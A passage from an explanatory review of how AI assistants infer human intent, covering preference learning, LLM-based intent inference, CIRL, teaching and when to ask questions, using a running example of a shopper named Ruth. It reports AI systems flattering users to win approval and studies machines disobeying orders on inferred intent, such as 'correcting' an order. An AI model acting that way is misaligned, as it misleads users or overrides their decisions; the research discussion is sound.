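The findings of Ghafouri and colleagues raise another problem. If a rater has no settled view of an answer, the detector has no true preference to find, and the reward model will learn to match the detector's output instead.

The detector may also have faults. Wu tested 15 language models as judges, most of them now well behind the best. When an experimenter calmly told them they had chosen the other answer, nine almost always objected. But under open social pressure, the typical model abandoned its choice about 91% of the time. Models trained on human preferences can also learn human biases, and a detector is unlikely to flag a bias it shares with the raters.

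How serious the objection is depends on the role raters play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes between treating their judgements as an extension, as evidence and as an authority. If a rater's choice is evidence about which answer is correct, it makes sense to discount it when it is probably mistaken. But if raters have the authority to decide how a system should behave, discounting their choices is more like throwing out votes because the voters seem irrational.

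## Using language models to infer intent

Ruth's assistant could give a language model all its information about her and have it infer what she wants. These models learn from an enormous amount of writing about why people do things, so they can suggest explanations that no programmer listed, such as that a neighbour asked for doughnuts. They can also use what Ruth says, which her purchase history doesn't record.

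Developers infer intent with a language model either by asking the model directly what a person intends or by making it one part of an explicit Bayesian calculation, for instance to estimate how likely someone with a given goal would be to say a given sentence. A direct answer still depends on an assumption about how people turn wants into actions, but nobody wrote that assumption down, so researchers have to work it out from the model's answers.

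### What a model assumes when asked directly

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) did this with five models from 2024 in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*. They first asked the models to predict people's choices in 9,831 gambling problems, such as choosing between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem. Under the simplest theory of rational choice, people take the option with the higher expected value, or average payoff. The table shows how closely the models' predictions, made with step-by-step reasoning, correlated with people's actual choices and with this theory.

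| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People's actual choices | – | 0.48 |

When GPT-4o was asked to predict people's choices, its predictions were much closer to the rational choices than to what people actually chose. This is partly because GPT-4o gave one all-or-nothing answer per problem, while the human figure is a proportion, but the pattern was similar when the researchers asked for proportions instead. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions were less rational but no more accurate, with a correlation of 0.48 with people's choices. Oddly, its answers came closer to people's choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

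The second task reversed the first by asking for preferences to be inferred from choices. It came from a 2017 psychology experiment by Jern and colleagues, in which observers ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Taking that sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. Another version used electric shocks, where accepting one shock to avoid two is weak evidence of liking it.

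For sweets, the observers' rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a rational Bayesian model. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with the observers' at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. People therefore assume others are far more rational than they really are, and GPT-4o's inferences show the same bias.

The experiment contained no record of what the choosers really liked, so this agreement doesn't show that GPT-4o's inferences about them were right. If observers share a mistaken idea of how people decide, a model that copies the idea will agree with them and make the same mistake.

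Suppose Ruth pays $5 for a charity raffle ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. Its expected value is $1, so an observer who thinks she weighs chances correctly will conclude that she gets at least $4 of pleasure from the raffle or wants to support the charity. But people often take risks for a small chance of a gain. If Ruth treats a 1% chance like a 6% chance, the ticket seems worth $6 to her, and she may only want the money. Her friends and GPT-4o could all agree that she bought it for pleasure or to support the charity, and still be wrong.

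Matching human observers is still useful for conversation, since people expect others to read them roughly this way. Liu and colleagues suggest that matching people's expectations and matching their behaviour should be separate aims, perhaps with separate models. They didn't ask people to predict choices in the same gambles, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o predicted those choices better or worse than a person would.

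### Newer models

The models in that study are now old, and later ones follow expected value even more closely in their own choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of a matched group of people. Models trained to reason chose almost rationally, and reordering the options or describing outcomes as losses instead of gains made little difference to their choices. Conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people. Comparisons between open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is an important cause of the difference.

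In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 gambled on 99% of trials when the gamble was worth more than the sure option and on 3% when it was worth less. The older GPT-4o mini gambled on 83% and 54%, respectively.

These results don't show how well newer models would predict people, because a model could choose by expected value and still predict that people won't. Testing that would require rerunning the prediction task of Liu and colleagues. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) comes closer, because its two models had to simulate real participants in lottery games. Both were more cautious than the participants, so models can evidently be wrong about people in more than one direction. They also did worse in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language.

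A language model can also make a human-like choice through a different process than people use. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked models to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Like people, the models chose the expensive product more often when the purchase was described as a treat. In people, this context is supposed to make price matter less and quality matter more, but only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both changes. A model like this might correctly predict that Ruth will buy the fancy jam as a treat, but misjudge what she will do when its price goes up.

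### Training a model on human choices

One way to correct a model that mispredicts people's choices is to train it on real ones. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a version of the open language model Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) trained to predict every choice in written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records cover more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and include the Iowa gambling task and the collection of gambles that Liu and colleagues used.

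Centaur's average log loss was 0.44 for participants left out of the training, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. It still predicted choices better when an experiment had a new cover story, such as magic carpets instead of spaceships, or a third option. It also beat the original Llama at predicting answers to logic problems, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

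Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubted that Centaur understood the experiments. On four tasks, they replaced the instructions with one to answer J every time. Centaur did not follow it, and its predictions still fitted the original participants' choices better than the psychologists' models did on all four. On two of the tasks, this was true even when Centaur was given only the sequence of earlier choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

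Centaur predicted better with the real instructions, so it makes some use of them. It was also trained to predict what participants do rather than to follow instructions, so ignoring a strange instruction is not strong evidence against it. But participants learn from the instructions what they should aim for, so a model that predicts so well without them may have learned more about people's habits than about their goals.

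Other critics question how human Centaur is. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur moves towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition.

That last complaint matters most for inferring intent. Even a perfect Centaur would only be the complete table of behaviour that Christiano imagined, which doesn't show which of Ruth's doughnuts are mistakes. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes an alternative called GeCCo that may be more useful here. In GeCCo, a language model writes psychological models as computer code, and these models have matched or beaten Centaur. A researcher can read the code and see which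 parts stand for wants and which for errors, though someone still has to judge whether the code separates them correctly.

Centaur's successors are also meant to model individuals. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) predicts a person's behaviour in one task from their behaviour in another. With this ability, an assistant could notice that Ruth never waits for a cheaper taxi and infer that she probably dislikes waiting for food too.

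### Adding words to inverse planning

In the second use, a language model doesn't name the goal. If a is what a person did, u is what they said and g is a candidate goal, the calculation is

P(g | a, u) ∝ P(u | g) P(a | g) P(g)

Suppose Ruth is in the kitchen, and the assistant thinks she is equally likely to be making soup, salad or cake. She takes out a chopping board and says, "Could you get the big bowl?"

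| Goal | Chance she takes out the board | Chance she asks for the big bowl | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Salad | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Cake | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Salad has a probability of 0.45 based on the board alone and 0.47 based on the request alone. Each clue leaves two good candidates, but only salad fits both clues.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system called CLIPS that does this for longer tasks:

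1. For each goal, it plans what the person and the assistant would do together. The plan includes Boltzmann noise.
2. It lists short commands that would summarise part of the plan, such as "hand over key 2".
3. A language model estimates how likely someone giving each command would be to use the words the assistant heard.
4. Bayes' rule combines this with the probability of the person's own actions.
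5. The assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that remain plausible.

The assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of what the person wants. Otherwise, if it had stood still so far, it would infer that the person has a goal that needs no help, because a joint plan for any other goal would have required it to move. CLIPS therefore updates only on what the person does and says.

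The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 household problems such as laying a table. The results table shows the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal.

| Method | Gem puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, using words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
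| GPT-4V, asked directly | 0.29 | – |
| Human judges | 0.67 | – |

In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the gem. CLIPS fetches both, whereas a system that follows the instruction literally fetches one. Similarly, when someone puts out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", an assistant has to work out that they want three of each. CLIPS can also help without knowing the person's goal. When there are two red doors and the person asks it to unlock one, it chooses the door that leads to both of the gems they are likely to want.

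These problems have a right answer, unlike the ranking of sweets, so the scores measure accuracy as well as resemblance to human judges. But the researchers wrote the person's words and moves, and that person plans sensibly and speaks helpfully, much as CLIPS assumes. GPT-4V was also an early image-reading model, so its score, barely above chance, is weak evidence of how well current models would do if asked directly.

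### Letting the language model predict the actions

CLIPS plans separately for every goal, which becomes too slow when there are many. The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in place of the planner. The robot and a human partner build a structure out of coloured blocks. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, so the robot has to infer what its partner's picture shows.

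For each candidate picture, a language model predicts what a person aiming for it would do next. The model compares these predictions with what the partner has done, and the robot uses the results as approximate likelihoods in Bayes' rule. Ordinary code checks that every move the robot proposes is physically possible, for example that a block has something underneath it.

Five graduate students each built with three versions of the robot. They needed an average of 5.2 steps with the full version and 6.4 with a version that didn't infer which picture they were building. Their average trust scores were 84.9 and 81.1, respectively. Five people are too few to establish a difference this small. The probability of the correct picture rose from its starting value of 0.25 with each update, but each task had only two updates.

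The third version used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and four of the five students gave up on it in frustration. In simulation, two such policies playing together had succeeded every time, in five steps. They had presumably learnt to work with partners like themselves rather than with people.

Replacing the planner with a language model makes the assumption about human error harder to see and change. CLIPS has a formula for that assumption, so a researcher can change β or add a bias. In the construction robot, the assumption is implicit in the language model's predictions about people. If the model predicts that people will act more rationally than they do, as GPT-4o did with gambles, the error enters the likelihoods and, through Bayes' rule, affects the inferred goal.

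### Proposing what a person could have done instead

An action is informative only in comparison with the alternatives, and earlier models needed a list of them. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, used a language model to write the list. Their stories describe everyday situations, such as two people at a food truck who share one burrito by taking turns biting it. The language model lists what else they might have done, such as fetching a knife or leaving. It then scores each option on how well it satisfies their desire, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes them to each other.

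An explicit model does the rest. It values an action as its reward minus its cost, where

cost = effort + risk × (1 − I)^γ

I is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. With γ = 1, an action with a risk of 5 causes a discomfort of 4 for near-strangers (I = 0.2) but only 0.5 for a close couple (I = 0.9). Observers who see two people share a burrito can therefore infer that the two are close, that they badly want the burrito, or that no knife was within reach. Learning that one of these is true makes the others less likely.

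In six experiments with 1,554 participants, people read such stories and judged the pair's desire, their relationship or the effort involved. The model's predictions correlated with the average judgements at about 0.99, including for stories not used to fit it. A version without the discomfort term hardly distinguished between colleagues and couples. The weights fitted to food stories also predicted judgements about other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a bed or confiding a secret, with a correlation of 0.977.

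These correlations are very high, but the couples are fictional, so the correlations again measure agreement with observers. The proposed alternatives are also only plausible, so the language model may list an option the person never had, such as a salad on an evening when Ruth's corner shop had sold out of salads.

### Intentions that users leave out

Working out what an incomplete request means is hard for an assistant partly because it has to keep track of what the person knows. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) tested models on five sets of written stories about people's beliefs, goals and actions. In a typical story, someone looks for an object in the wrong place because they didn't see it move. When asked directly, GPT-5.4 averaged 73% and GPT-OSS-120B, the best model tested this way, averaged 78%.

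The researchers then made the models record, step by step, what each character had seen, what they therefore believed and what they would do. GPT-5.4's average rose by 23 points, and Claude Opus reached 96%. Even the smallest models scored above 92%. Just telling the models to organise their answers this way helped much less, so the gain came mainly from storing the beliefs outside the model and checking each answer against them. The stories have clear rules about who can see what, which real life often lacks.

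Giving a model more detail doesn't necessarily help it infer intent. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on 400 household scenes in which someone does a few chores and then makes a vague request, like "Could you pass that?" One method had the model reason about the person's goal and then about what to do. The other gave the model extra descriptions and pictures generated from the text of the scene. The methods did not differ significantly with any of four models, up to GPT-5, at any of four levels of ambiguity. The strength of the model and the difficulty of the request mattered more. This makes sense, because a picture generated from a description contains no new evidence about what the person wants.

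*AURA* (2026) measured how much of a user's unstated need an assistant's answer covers, using GPT-4o mini and 100 questions. Literal answers covered 22%, an ordinary assistant that could reason and look things up covered 73%, and one that first inferred the user's intent covered 80%. Inferring intent therefore added 7 points, far less than the 51-point gain from literal answers to the ordinary assistant. It also made results 9 points worse on questions that hid a longer-term goal, and its benefit was no longer significant when the researchers removed the worked examples from the prompt.

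Some intentions can't be inferred from the information an assistant already has. *iPrefBench* (2026) gives phone agents a record of the user's past activity and lets them question a simulated user. The seven frontier agents it tested struggled most with information they could get only by asking. *π-Bench* (2026) records whether an assistant inferred a hidden requirement or needed the user to provide it. Intentions can also change partway through a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tests how models handle this, using simulated users who revise their requests.

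All these tests need a known intention to score against. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gets one by deleting some of the details from a full description of an image. An assistant then tries to recover them before a simulated user runs out of patience. Its answers can be checked exactly against the full description, but the simulated user always wants what that description says. The test therefore doesn't cover people who want a red bicycle in the picture but are tempted by a blue one, or who ask for something they will regret.

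### What people say about themselves

Real users explain themselves, which can settle questions that their purchases leave open. If Ruth says "nothing else was open", the assistant learns that she believed the grocer was closed, and it can check whether that was true. If she says her sister is staying, that explains the second doughnut. If she says "I shouldn't have bought that", she may be expressing regret, which Armstrong gave as an example of evidence for what someone really wants.

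How much the assistant can learn from this last sentence depends on why people say it. Allowing for temptation, the assistant had raised its probability that Ruth likes doughnuts to 0.59 after she bought three. Suppose someone who prefers salad would say "I shouldn't have bought that" after 60% of doughnuts, and a doughnut-lover would say it after 20%, mostly out of politeness. Hearing it once lowers the probability to 0.32. But if Ruth likes to see herself as a healthy eater, she might say it after 60% of doughnuts even if she loves them. The assistant then learns nothing from the sentence, and the probability stays at 0.59.

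A language model can estimate how often people in general say such things, but it may not have the information to tell which kind of person Ruth is. Repetition makes this problem worse. If she says the sentence on all three evenings and the assistant treats each time as separate evidence, the probability falls to 0.05. If the sentence is just a habit, the second and third times should hardly change the probability.

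People also invent reasons and believe them, as Wu's experiment with secretly swapped answers showed. Ruth may say she bought the doughnut because she was hungry, and a language model will rate this as plausible, since hungry people do buy food. If she had eaten a sandwich on the train, her explanation is a rationalisation. The model is especially easy to mislead here because it learnt what counts as a good reason from people's explanations of their own behaviour.

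Language models may also flatter users, because developers train them partly on what users approve of. Suppose the assistant offers Ruth two interpretations of her week: that she treats herself after hard days, or that she can't walk past the shop window. She will probably prefer the first, whichever is true. An assistant that learns from her approval will then learn to favor flattering interpretations, whether or not they are true.

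The same problem affects the assistant that learnt Ruth's errors from her messages about wanting salad. If she sent them because she likes to think of herself as someone who eats salad, some of the doughnuts it counted as mistakes may have been what she wanted.

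## Testing an inferred intent and acting on it

Ruth's messages about salad may only reflect how she likes to see herself, so her assistant needs another way to check what it has inferred. It can't compare its inference with her true reward function, because nobody, including Ruth, has a record of it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that this is the normal situation. Engineers infer rewards when they can't write them down, so a good score against a known reward is weak evidence of accuracy in real use.

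Researchers have several partial tests instead. Each one can rule out some mistakes, but a wrong inference about Ruth could still pass it.

| Test | What the assistant would do | A wrong inference that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recover known rewards | Simulate shoppers with chosen wants and try to infer them | Any that is wrong because Ruth decides differently from the simulated shoppers |
| Predict held-out behaviour | Set aside ten evenings and predict them | She loves doughnuts, when in fact she gives in to temptation |
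| Predict behaviour in changed circumstances | Predict what she buys after moving house | The same, if her new walk also passes a tempting window |
| Compare rival models of the person | Infer her wants under several assumptions about her errors | She eats the doughnuts herself, if no model includes the neighbour |
| Ask for later endorsement | Ask her next week whether it understood her | She treats herself after hard days, if she likes that account of herself |

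### Scoring an inference when the answer is known

Researchers know the true reward function of a simulated person, but they still have to decide how to score the inferred one. The oldest method is to train a policy on the inferred reward function and see how it behaves. If the policy does badly, the reward function may be wrong or the training may have failed. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) therefore compares reward functions directly, using a distance that ignores rescaling and potential shaping.

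Different measures can also give different results. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) scored inferences about 500 known reward functions in three ways: the reward lost by acting on the inference, the difference in predicted paths, and the difference in the reward numbers. The three scores were only loosely related, with a consistency of 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Whether a method "recovers the reward" therefore depends on what its users need the reward for. Ruth's assistant needs to stock the right food, so the first measure matters most in her case.

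Researchers can also assign a goal to real people, as they did with the Lunar Lander players. The people make real mistakes, and the researchers know what they are trying to do. But someone who has agreed to land a spacecraft is not torn between landing it and doing something else, so the test leaves out the conflicts that make Ruth hard to understand.

### Why good prediction does not prove the reading right

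The usual way to test an inference on real data is to withhold some demonstrations and predict them, which Arora and Doshi describe as a check on how well the inference generalises. Even this test has been rare in some fields. In 2021, *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* used a driver model based on inverse reinforcement learning as its case study because such models were increasingly popular and nobody had yet validated them.

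Bad predictions are probably a sign that a model is wrong about something, but a model can predict well and still be wrong about what the person wants. Behaviour cloning predicted players' moves better than SC-AIRL did, without inferring what the players wanted.

Suppose the assistant compares two accounts of Ruth, who buys a doughnut on 80 of 100 evenings. In the first, she loves doughnuts and buys one with a probability of 0.8. In the second, she prefers salad but gives in to temptation, and because this account slightly underestimates the temptation, it gives a doughnut a probability of 0.7. Both accounts make a doughnut the most likely purchase every evening, so both predict correctly 80% of the time. The full record is 13 times more probable under the first account, even though the second is right about what she wants.

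If Ruth then takes the detour around the shop once, the odds shift towards the second account by the same factor of 20 as before, which outweighs the evidence from the previous hundred evenings. As a remedy, Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and concentrating on getting those right. But it is hard to know which predictions those are, because the assistant would recognise the detour as important only if it already suspected temptation.

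### Changed circumstances, rival models and second thoughts

An inferred reward function should remain useful when circumstances change, so the most direct test is to change them. Inferred reward functions often fail this test. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues trained new agents from scratch using reward functions that had worked for the agents trained alongside them. Some of the new agents failed to learn the intended behaviour.

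Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* why a low error on the original data offers little protection when an assistant acts on an inferred reward function. Suppose the function is 10 too high in one situation out of a thousand and exact in the rest. Its average error is only 0.01, but an assistant that seeks the highest inferred reward will aim for the one situation where the function is wrong. Fluri and colleagues proved that a sufficiently low average error guarantees a small loss, but that for any fixed error, some data distributions still allow a large loss.

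A failed prediction about a real person is harder to interpret. If Ruth moves house and stops buying doughnuts, the assistant may have misread her, or what she wants may have changed with her surroundings.

Comparing rival models needs no new data. Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of misspecification, so it makes sense to check how much an inference depends on the model. After three doughnuts, the model with only noise gave a probability of 0.97 that Ruth likes doughnuts, and the model with temptation gave 0.59. This gap suggests that the assistant's confidence comes mostly from its assumption about her errors. If every plausible model recommended the same groceries, the assistant could act without deciding between them. But agreement is less reassuring when the models are too similar. Ten models that all assume Ruth knows the grocer's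 opening hours will all be mistaken if she doesn't.

Finally, the assistant can ask Ruth afterwards whether it understood her. She knows things that her purchases don't reveal, and she may notice a mistake that no model on the list includes. However, people may defend choices they never made, as the experiment with swapped answers showed. The assistant can also win her approval by changing what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so measuring whether preferences are satisfied can't show whether a system respects people or shapes what they come to want. If the assistant fills the kitchen with doughnuts for a year and Ruth then approves, her approval is poor evidence that it was right at the start. It would learn more by asking before it acts, without revealing which answer it expects.

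### A game in which only the person knows the reward

Since no test settles the matter, the assistant has to act while it is still unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. It has a person and a machine as players, and both receive the same reward:

reward at each step = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the situation, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the machine's action, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as the person acts.

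CIRL differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the machine's aim is always to satisfy the person, and only its information about how to do so changes. Watching someone make coffee every morning should not give it the goal of getting coffee for itself. Second, the person has a reason to teach the machine, for example by showing it where the spare beans are, which someone making coffee as efficiently as possible would never do.

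Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to illustrate the value of teaching. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| The person makes | Worth | The machine then makes | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
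| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

An expert working alone would make two staples. With the machine watching, the person should make one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1. This is the best choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The example shows that even a perfectly rational person can violate the standard assumption that people demonstrate a task in the way that is best for the task itself.

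They also tested teaching in a simulated grid with several rewarding areas. An expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learnt little about the rest. A teacher visited other good areas too. The robot made better inferences from teaching than from expert demonstrations on all three measures, in grids with three features and with ten.

The analysis assumes that the person knows θ, that θ stays fixed and that the players can coordinate perfectly beforehand. The first assumption fails if Ruth is unsure what she wants, and the second fails if her wants change between noon and six.

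### When people act to teach

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) relaxed the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Their simulated person follows the Boltzmann model, but values each action partly for what the robot will learn from it. The robot's inference accounts for this by interpreting actions pragmatically, much as a listener considers why a speaker chose certain words.

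In one example, a cook wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. The cook waits one turn instead of adding spinach. A robot that reads actions literally assumes that the cook behaves as if the robot already knew the recipe, and fails to work out the goal. A pragmatic robot reasons that a cook who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it infers soup. The table shows how often the pair made the right dish when there were four recipes.

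| The cook's rationality | Literal robot, cook who ignores what it learns | Pragmatic robot, cook who teaches |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching makes little difference when the cook is very erratic, because the robot can't tell a hint from a slip. In both pairs the table compares, the robot is right about whether the person is teaching, so the table doesn't show what happens when a robot expects teaching and gets none. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game where both players share a reward, a literal robot with a teaching person does better than a robot that expects teaching from a person who isn't doing any. A designer who doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet therefore has a reason to prefer the literal robot. Ruth buys doughnuts for reasons unrelated to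 her assistant, so the assistant would make the worse mistake if it treated them as hints.

A good teacher also has to know what the learner currently believes. Fisac and colleagues assumed the person could work this out. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had the simulated person estimate the robot's beliefs from its actions. This helped the robot infer the right goal, except at β = 0.5, where the person acted so randomly that the robot's beliefs kept going back and forth. At β = 10, the person estimated the robot's beliefs accurately sooner than at β = 5, but the robot ended up less confident in the true goal. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people produce fewer teaching actions. Like Fisac and colleagues, they tested their method only on simulated people.

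### When to depart from an order

Suppose Ruth orders 40 litres of milk but probably means 4. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when a machine should disobey an order. In their model, a person gives a series of orders with some random error. An obedient machine carries out each order, while an inferring machine uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

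If a machine's model of the person is correct, acting on the intent it infers provably never does worse on average than obeying orders. It does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes, but only because the machine sometimes disobeys. The possible gain is larger with a more erratic person, but it takes longer to achieve because each order contains less information about what the person wants.

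The proof depends on the machine's model being correct. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues removed some features the person cared about from the model. The machine then disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient, and it still did better than the order-following machine, so it is safer to include too many possible motives than too few. Suppose an assistant's model covers taste, price and health but not favours to neighbours. When Ruth orders a dozen doughnuts for next door, the order looks like an error, and the assistant may "correct" it to two.

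They also propose a check for missing features:

1. The machine obeys the first few orders, ten in their simulation, whatever it infers.
2. For each of these orders, it finds the reward function that best explains that order alone.
3. It checks whether it would have chosen the same action under that reward function.
4. If it often would not, its model is probably missing something, so it goes on obeying.

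With the right features, some reward function can nearly always explain a single order. The check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were missing.

This check doesn't detect every kind of error. The simulated people made only random mistakes, whereas Ruth's may be systematic. If the shop window tempts her into ordering doughnuts every evening, a love of doughnuts explains each order perfectly, so the assistant passes its own check and learns the wrong preference. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

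### Asking about what the teaching missed

Often the machine can ask the person what they intend. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied how to choose the questions when someone has already demonstrated a task but paid attention to only part of it. For example, a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot could wrongly conclude that distance from people doesn't matter.

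Their method works in four steps:

1. The robot sorts the features of the task into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those that are irrelevant. It uses patterns in the demonstrations to find the neglected ones and a language model to find the irrelevant ones.
2. It keeps what it learnt about the well-taught features, discards what it learnt about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones count for almost nothing.
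3. It shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Its remaining uncertainty is mostly about the neglected features, so the movements tend to differ in those.
4. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on that.

In simulations, a robot arm carried objects past a stove, a laptop and a person. Merker and colleagues measured the true reward of the movements that the robot ranked highest. Their method scored 13.0% higher after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten, than a standard method that gave all the demonstrations equal weight. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions.

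They then tested the method on 12 people, each of whom answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. Correcting the robot's initial beliefs and explaining its uncertainty both significantly improved what it learnt, and each helped more when combined with the other. People found questions with explanations easier to answer and their purpose clearer. But they didn't feel better able to express what the robot needed to know, and they showed no significant preference for explanations.

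In the simulations, when the person had neglected just one feature, explained questions helped at first, but the robot's performance declined as it asked more of them. A person who thinks only about distance from people reveals nothing about how to balance it against distance from the laptop. One participant in the user study was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

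The researchers told the 12 participants what the robot should achieve and told the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected. The study therefore shows that good questions help people convey a goal they already have in mind, but Ruth may have to work out her answer as she gives it.

### Doughnuts, salad or a question

The value of a question depends on how likely its answer is to change what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant allows for temptation, so after three doughnuts it assigns a probability of 0.59 that Ruth likes doughnuts and 0.41 that she prefers salad. It can stock one or the other, or interrupt her with a question, which makes her worse off by 0.1. Assume for now that she answers correctly.

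| Option | Value if she likes doughnuts | Value if she prefers salad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock doughnuts | 2 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Stock salad | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Ask, then stock what she wants | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.49 |

The assistant should ask. With these values, asking is best whenever the probability that she likes doughnuts is between 0.05 and 0.9. Outside that range, her answer is so unlikely to change the decision that the assistant should not disturb her.

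The assistant that ignored temptation had reached a probability of 0.97. It calculates an expected value of 1.94 for stocking doughnuts and 1.87 for asking, so it doesn't ask. Its wrong model has made it overconfident, which keeps it from discovering the error. This is a good reason to base the decision on several rival models and to ask whenever they lead to different choices.

Ruth's answer may also be wrong. If she names her true preference only 80% of the time, asking is worth 1.17, slightly less than stocking doughnuts without asking.

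Now suppose a box of doughnuts at home would do real harm to someone trying to give them up, so stocking them is worth −2 if she prefers salad. The expected value of stocking doughnuts is then 0.36 and that of stocking salad is 0.41, so salad becomes the better guess even though she probably likes doughnuts. Asking is worth 1.01 even if her answer is right only 80% of the time, and an unreliable answer becomes more valuable as the possible harm from a mistake grows.

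The calculation assumes that there is a single fact about what Ruth wants and that asking her can uncover it. But she may sincerely answer salad if the assistant asks at noon and doughnuts if it asks at six outside the shop.

### Which want to serve

"What Ruth wants" could mean at least three things: the doughnut she craves at six, the doughnuts she habitually buys, or the salad she would choose on reflection. More data could describe all three more precisely, but choosing between them requires a normative assumption. Common training methods make this choice implicitly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

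The case for correcting people's errors is that they often want help with them. Someone who asks for a reminder to take a pill wants the assistant to make up for their forgetfulness. If Ruth says she wants to stop buying doughnuts, an assistant that keeps supplying them because she keeps eating them is ignoring what she said. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make this argument for society as a whole. They think raw preferences often reproduce the failures people say they want to escape. For instance, people say they want accurate answers but reward answers that agree with them.

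The objection from autonomy is that Ruth is entitled to run her own life, including the parts she runs badly. She doesn't have to justify buying a doughnut to the assistant. The assistant may also be wrong about which purchases are mistakes, and if it overrules her, she has fewer chances to show that it is wrong. Calling her reflective choice the "real" one is also questionable, because guilt or fashion may influence the diet she plans at noon.

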